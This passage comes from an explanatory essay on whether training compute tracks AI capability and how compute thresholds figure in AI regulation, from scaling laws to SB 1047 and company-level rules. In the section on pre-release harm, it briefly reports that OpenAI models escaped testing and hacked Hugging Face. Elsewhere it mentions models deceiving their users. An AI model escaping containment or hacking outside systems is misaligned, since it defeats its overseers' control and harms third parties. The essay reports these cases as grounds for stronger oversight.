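| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $140 million |
| A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $700 million |

These figures cover only chip time, and leave out staff, data and everything that came before the run. They may also be too low for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $560 million instead of $140 million. As reinforcement learning grows, two models with the same compute total may therefore differ widely in cost and in the number of chips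 they used.

If compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the cost of the largest run has to grow about 3.7-fold a year. Company spending has kept roughly that pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing that compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Anthropic bought about half of this compute under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones.

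Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep growing this fast for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can expand by taking a larger share. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to keep growing fourfold a year, annual investment in chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion, would have to more than double every year.

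### Where the rest of the compute goes

Final training runs, which produce released models, account for a minority of what developers spend on research and development (R&D) compute. Epoch AI first estimated this for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu then did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
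|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the R&D totals come from company documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu listed the models each company released, shifting the period by one quarter because developers pay for training some months before release. They took each model's training compute, including post-training, from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. To see how much the uncertainties mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation and prices, and also for compute where developers had published too little.

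The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only compute it bought from other companies. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. These caveats are unlikely to raise the share of final runs from a tenth or a fifth to more than half.

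The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. A frontier developer has to try many ideas to find the few that work in a large model, while a follower can copy those and should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm the explanation.

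Developers also divide their chips between R&D and inference for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training, a figure from a press report, and about $2.7 billion for inference, which it calculated from the company's reported profit margin. Better figures exist for 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

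Anthropic spent more than half of the $8.9 billion, or at least $4.5 billion, on R&D in six months. At the prices used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 3% of that R&D spending. Anthropic uses different chips on different terms and trained several models, so the share it actually spent on final runs is unknown. But a company that spends this much on R&D while keeping most of its released models under 10^26 FLOP must use most of its computing for something other than those models' final runs.

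An overseer who watches only final runs therefore misses most of the research, including the experiments that make the next model cheaper to train. The overseer can also miss whole models, because an unreleased model may be large and capable without ever having a "final" run. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so a large unannounced run could easily fit within ordinary research capacity. The cost of a final run is also a better guide to what a follower would have to pay than to what the leader spent because, as Denain and Wu note, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

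Seeing the rest would require information on how a developer uses all its chips, and some proposals would go further and cap research compute directly. Anthropic has begun to publish a little information about its own compute use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures that the company wants other developers to report too. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose this measure partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These figures cover a single week and depend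 on how Anthropic categorized its own work. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures themselves.

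## How closely training compute tracks capability

Developers buy compute on this scale because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. They came to expect this partly because of experiments published in 2020 and 2022 that measured how a model's loss falls as training runs grow. But loss is only part of what makes a model capable, and developers have since found several ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

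### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the size of the run. For their 2020 study at OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that if a developer divides its compute well between parameters and tokens, the loss follows a simple curve:

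loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each 11% reduction in loss takes another tenfold increase in compute. But the improvement was very regular, and some of the trends in the study held over a more than ten-million-fold range. A developer could therefore use small runs to forecast the loss of a large one before starting it.

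Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured large models. A developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

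loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Training cannot remove the 1.69, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) grow. The two exponents are similar, so the best use of extra compute is to raise N and D at about the same rate, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. For the models of the time, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but its corrected constants support the same ratio.

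DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 60% for Gopher. DeepMind got a noticeably better model from about the same compute, mainly by training a smaller model on more data.

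Developers now often depart from this ratio on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama model on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.95 for such a model, slightly worse than Chinchilla's, even though it used about 20% more compute. (Meta also had newer data and methods, which the formula ignores.)

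### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws can forecast loss well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is much harder.

Training compute is hard to match to capability partly because of how tests are scored. Suppose further training raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer on a multiple-choice question from 0.20 to 0.30. The loss on that answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but if the model assigns 0.35 to a wrong answer, it still gets the question wrong and its score doesn't change. On long tasks, scores can instead jump suddenly. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 50-step task only about 8% of the time if it can't correct its mistakes. At 99% per step, it will succeed about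 60% of the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published data that allow a direct comparison of loss and ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress, and released figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now at Anthropic, replied that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these examples:

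| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Pre-training helped too, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and neither had that training. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

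Even when the losses are known, nobody has a good way to infer abilities from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute, such as better model designs, better data and better settings for the training step. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months. That makes 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to three. If a result takes C FLOP today, then t years later it should take

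C ÷ 3^t

A result that took 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Ordinary progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten in a little over two years.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and Epoch AI notes that the study covers only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and looks at models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls, and arrives at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a result that first took 10^26 FLOP:

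| Rate of progress | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 22 months | 6.9 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold a year | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The two highest rates probably overstate how fast methods improve, because a developer that is catching up can also train on the outputs of more advanced models. But the source of the gains matters little when estimating how soon others could match a dangerous model. Epoch AI points out that if software progress is fast enough, novices could afford to train models that help with biological weapons soon after the first such models appear.

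*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, compares three estimates whose halving times all fall between six and eight months. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the falling price of open models. They measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck.

Researchers also don't fully understand where the gains came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations from that period, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They argue that much of the rest comes from improvements that save more compute at larger scales, above all the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer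 that language models use today. If so, the threefold average may be too high for small developers, because they gain less from the same improvements.

Progress can also come in bursts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Mowshowitz concludes from the slow period that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. Pre-training methods may still have improved during that time, because a developer can also use better methods to make a model cheaper at the same loss. The recent acceleration is less certain. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Even if the acceleration is real, loss figures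 alone can't show whether it came from better methods or larger runs.

### Reinforcement learning

According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 10% more pre-training compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%. Reinforcement learning has achieved far more with similar amounts of compute. In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI guesses that o1's additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

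OpenAI has not confirmed o1's base model or training compute. o1 also writes out much more reasoning before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation during use. DeepSeek has published more about R1-Zero, which it trained from the DeepSeek-V3 base model. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

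Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The effect is also visible across the industry. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

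Reinforcement learning may not keep producing such large gains from so little additional compute. It did so partly because developers had used so little compute on it before. Epoch AI estimated in the same article that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If a developer starts with reinforcement learning at 10% of its pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's whole compute budget, and total compute might again become a better guide to capability. Total compute would still not measure the quality of the tasks and scoring, on which the results depend heavily.

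### More computation at the time of use

Training compute stops growing when training stops, but users can still get more out of the finished model. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The user still has to find a correct answer among them. This is easy when a computer can check the answers, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests, but much harder for an essay or a business plan.

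These attempts use little compute compared with training. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers immediately might need only 10^24 if the model can use enough inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model has practically no chance of success on any of them.

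Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets a Claude model work with files and other programs and makes it much better at programming without further training. Epoch AI also found that o3 does considerably better with tools than without them. Tools and long reasoning make training compute a poor measure of what a model can do in absolute terms, but they often leave the ranking of models unchanged because both large and small models can use them.

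### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. In ordinary pre-training, each example gives a model only the actual next token in a text, such as "Paris". A teacher can provide a probability for every possible token, including the wrong answers that were nearly right, so each example carries more information. A developer without access to those probabilities can still train the student on text the teacher generated.

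The savings can be very large. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated much of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that producing synthetic text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute, an unusually high share.

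Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability more than the other methods do, because the student model's compute total can leave out most of the computation behind its abilities. Somebody must first train the teacher model, so distillation mostly helps developers follow the frontier with less compute. But a company can also distill its own model, by training a very large one, keeping it internal, and releasing a smaller one that learned from it.

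### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. In a post on X on 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a main author of the 2020 scaling study, wrote that these models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that some of the models used considerably less. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects capabilities to improve even faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore miss strong models, and Anthropic now supports a threshold of 10^25.

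McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. The figure includes post-training, but it is unclear whether it also includes synthetic data, discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, or the training of a teacher model. Of these, the teacher's training could matter most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, a total for Opus 4.8 alone would be a poor guide to the compute needed to build such a model without Mythos.

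The disclosure doesn't look especially self-serving. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that it helps competitors, and he expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. He also said Anthropic can't see other companies' training data, so the comparison is a guess.

The usual estimates of progress also account for part of this result. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, matching Grok 4 (July 2025, an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP) would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in November 2026. The frontier had moved well beyond Grok 4 by then, so models under 10^26 FLOP that pushed it further need additional explanation. Reinforcement learning, distillation and unusually good pre-training methods may have contributed, but without compute totals for each model, nobody outside Anthropic can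 tell how much.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised compute thresholds two years earlier in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments should not expect a fixed threshold to identify the dangerous models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. By the usual formula, the Llama model used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model is used, and according to Ansari's summary, she denies that risk rises consistently with compute.

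Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands what thresholds are for. In their view, compute should be a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of those models should then determine which safety measures they need. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, whereas a regulator can't test a model until it exists or count its users until it is released. They also accept that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, although a better understanding of the risks might justify raising it.

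This answers Hooker's point about precision, because a filter that catches a harmless model only leads to some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a filter set at 10^26 FLOP now misses some of the most capable models. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore works only if somebody keeps the threshold up to date. Hooker's doubts about fixed thresholds look well founded after only two years, but her critics are still right that no other measure is available so early.

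### Comparing models within a year and across years

Compute tracks capability most closely among models that one developer trains at about the same time. The scaling experiments compared such models, using the same methods and similar data but different model sizes. If a developer trains two models with the same recipe but gives one ten times the compute, it is reasonable to expect that one to be clearly better.

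If two developers train models in the same year, a small difference in training compute is weak evidence that one model is more capable. About one year of progress in pre-training methods has the same effect as tripling compute, and one company may well be a year ahead of another. Differences in post-training can have an even larger effect. A hundredfold difference in compute is probably still informative, unless the model with less compute was trained on a stronger model's outputs.

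Comparing the training compute of models from different years requires a correction for the date, and the size of that correction is uncertain. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an equally capable model in December 2026 would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. If it falls 16-fold each year, the model would need only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. So when a developer reports that a model with some dangerous ability took a certain amount of compute, an overseer learns that this amount is enough. Other developers will probably need less, and the overseer can't tell from the original figure how much less.

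## Why governance proposals focus on large runs

Several laws and many proposals cover developers based on training compute, although it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The argument for this rests on four claims: few organisations can afford large runs, the chips they need are hard to hide, developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and a model can do harm before its release. One can accept some of these claims without the others. A government that only wants to know about large runs needs much less of the argument than one that wants the power to stop them.

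### Few developers can afford a large run

Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices. A rule that starts at 10^26 therefore leaves out university groups and most start-ups, and applies to companies that can pay for safety tests. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies, including Mistral in France, had spent more than $10 million. Clark expected the EU's threshold of 10^25 to cover more companies than regulators anticipated.

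The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made a similar objection to a draft federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold. That figure seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but he is right about cost, since a well-funded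 start-up can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Others see the same thresholds as a protection for small companies. In June 2026 Joshua Achiam criticised compute-based rules, and Yo Shavit defended them on these grounds. Both have worked at OpenAI. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had already argued in detail that if a law required tests for dangerous abilities and had no threshold, every developer would have to run them on every new model, and only the largest companies could afford that. This is a good argument against having no filter, but it doesn't address Sacks's view that the rules should cover only true frontier companies.

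A more serious problem is that the cost of training a model with dangerous abilities falls faster than the cost of compute. At the pace of chip improvement that Heim and Koessler cite, a run of a given size becomes ten times cheaper in about seven years. But if algorithms also improve threefold a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold in about 19 months. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, rules for large runs can't stop people from using it. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more companies but still misses more of the dangerous models.

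Transformer replies that thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks, from abilities that no model has yet. If these abilities appear first in the largest models, regulators can look for them there and raise the threshold when they find nothing. The assumption that they will appear there first was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that some frontier models use less than 10^26 FLOP. Even where it holds, watching a few leading companies gives everyone else only some months of warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect the leading companies to need special rules even if dangerous models spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier, though they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

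### The chips are hard to hide and easy to count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. One of the paper's examples is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The largest sites now draw about 40 times as much. But a developer could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding a site doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

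Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, for example, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute can be measured because chips have known speeds, so anyone who can count a developer's chips can work out how large a training run it could carry out. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so an overseer can rule out a run of that size by a developer with only that many chips. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues distinguish a cluster's capacity from the compute used to train a particular model. A regulator and a developer may still count the compute used for a model differently.

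A few companies dominate the most difficult steps in the AI chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs when the paper appeared. Google's TPUs now compete with Nvidia's chips but depend on the same manufacturing. The United States has used this concentration to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Critics worry that these controls push China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken future controls.

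All four properties matter most for large clusters. In response to Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that some plans for international agreements assume that unmonitored clusters are too small to be dangerous, and that this may soon be false. Detecting a run from outside is realistic at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, doubtful at 10^25 and very difficult at 10^24, because smaller runs need fewer chips and less power. At 40% utilisation, performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, whose servers draw around 41 megawatts. Performing 10^25 in the same time takes a tenth as many chips and about 4 megawatts, and 10^24 takes only 325 chips and 0.4 megawatts.

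Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other methods for small, specialised models. They would exempt small-scale computing anyway, partly to protect people's privacy.

### Developers can estimate compute in advance

Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute a run will take long before anyone can test the model. Heim and Koessler add that an early estimate lets the developer take precautions in time, such as securing the cluster before it contains any weights worth stealing.

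Proponents see two other advantages in measuring compute. A cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model. Distillation is the main exception. Test scores are easier to manipulate, since a developer may be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less capable.

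Heim and Koessler accept the obvious objection that an estimate of training compute is available early but isn't much help to a regulator in judging risk. Caputo (2025) raises a further problem, arguing that the period when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs is ending. In that period, regulators could identify the companies involved by tracking their resources, and could roughly predict how much better the next model would be. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning may also extend a run because it is going well, so even its own estimate can turn out too low.

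Developers can test a model's capabilities before training ends by evaluating checkpoints. But these tests can't happen until the run has started, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still training.

Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is a crude measure of risk, it should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notification and testing. In their view, regulators should decide on heavier duties after they see the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Heim and Koessler would also allow a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and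 copyright, should not depend on compute.

### A model can do harm before release

In most industries, the law restricts the sale or use of harmful products but mostly doesn't regulate their development. Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to include restrictions on sale and use but consider them insufficient. A copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators can't find every copy. Hackers or insiders can also steal model weights that a developer meant to keep private, and a criminal group or hostile state won't follow rules about how to use them.

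Some dangers also don't depend on how many people use a model. A single user could ask it to design a pathogen and then share the design widely. Internal use can be riskier than public use if security is poor, because a model inside the company may have access to private code and its own weights. These concerns became less theoretical in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that OpenAI then asked for a stronger version of a law it had opposed. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice that year.

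One objection is that these problems come from poor security and have little to do with the size of the run, since a smaller model with internet access might have done the same damage. If so, the law should require good containment and protection of weights from every company whose models could cause serious harm, even if it has no large run in progress. This seems right, but lawmakers would still have to decide which companies to cover. The duty also has to begin before the model is finished, when expected compute is one of the few things a company can report.

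### Regulating uses, and the veto of SB 1047

Use-based rules apply to what people do with AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. They leave developers free to experiment and suit harms that depend on the setting. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Read literally, the bill might have required a company that advertised a job on social media to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Use-based rules also offer little protection against a model that deceives its own users, because those users usually can't detect the problem.

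California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also gave weight to how models are used when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), they would also have needed annual outside audits and the ability to shut their models down promptly.

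In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing that could keep pace with it. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought California might have to act alone.

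Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules on use let companies develop unsafe systems and then rely on unenforceable restrictions. Wiener told KQED that people were already attempting the harms the bill described, and that large models could make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

Newsom's warning has partly come true, since some frontier models now fall below SB 1047's threshold. But these are general-purpose models from one of the largest developers, and he was worried about small, specialised ones. His objections also imply opposite changes to the law, since covering dangerous small models would broaden it and sparing the basic functions of large systems would narrow it. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Moses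 writes that in September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on stronger measures, including kill switches and auditors embedded in companies.

### Regulating companies or tested abilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare these companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can focus on the product, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI company can likewise create dangers that don't come from any one model, for example by vetting staff badly or failing to protect an important algorithm. Rules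 for the whole company also avoid the question of when a retrained model counts as a new one.

Final runs use only a minority of R&D compute, so a rule for the whole company also covers much that a rule for individual runs would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more than $1 billion, while MiniMax and Z.ai probably spend well below that, so a rule with that threshold would spare smaller companies but also miss some capable followers. A large company might try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could prevent this with tests of common control like those in banking law, especially since so few companies would be involved.

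LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones in its comments on a draft report on frontier AI policy in California. It considers compute the clearest and most verifiable measure for now, though it would ideally combine compute with other measures. The investment firm a16z proposes using revenue instead in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. The firm has an interest in the answer because it invests in start-ups, and a revenue test could exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell. Mixed tests may work better. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a new California bill whose strictest duties apply only to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier R&D in twelve months and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A condition like this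 would largely meet Sacks's concern about start-ups.

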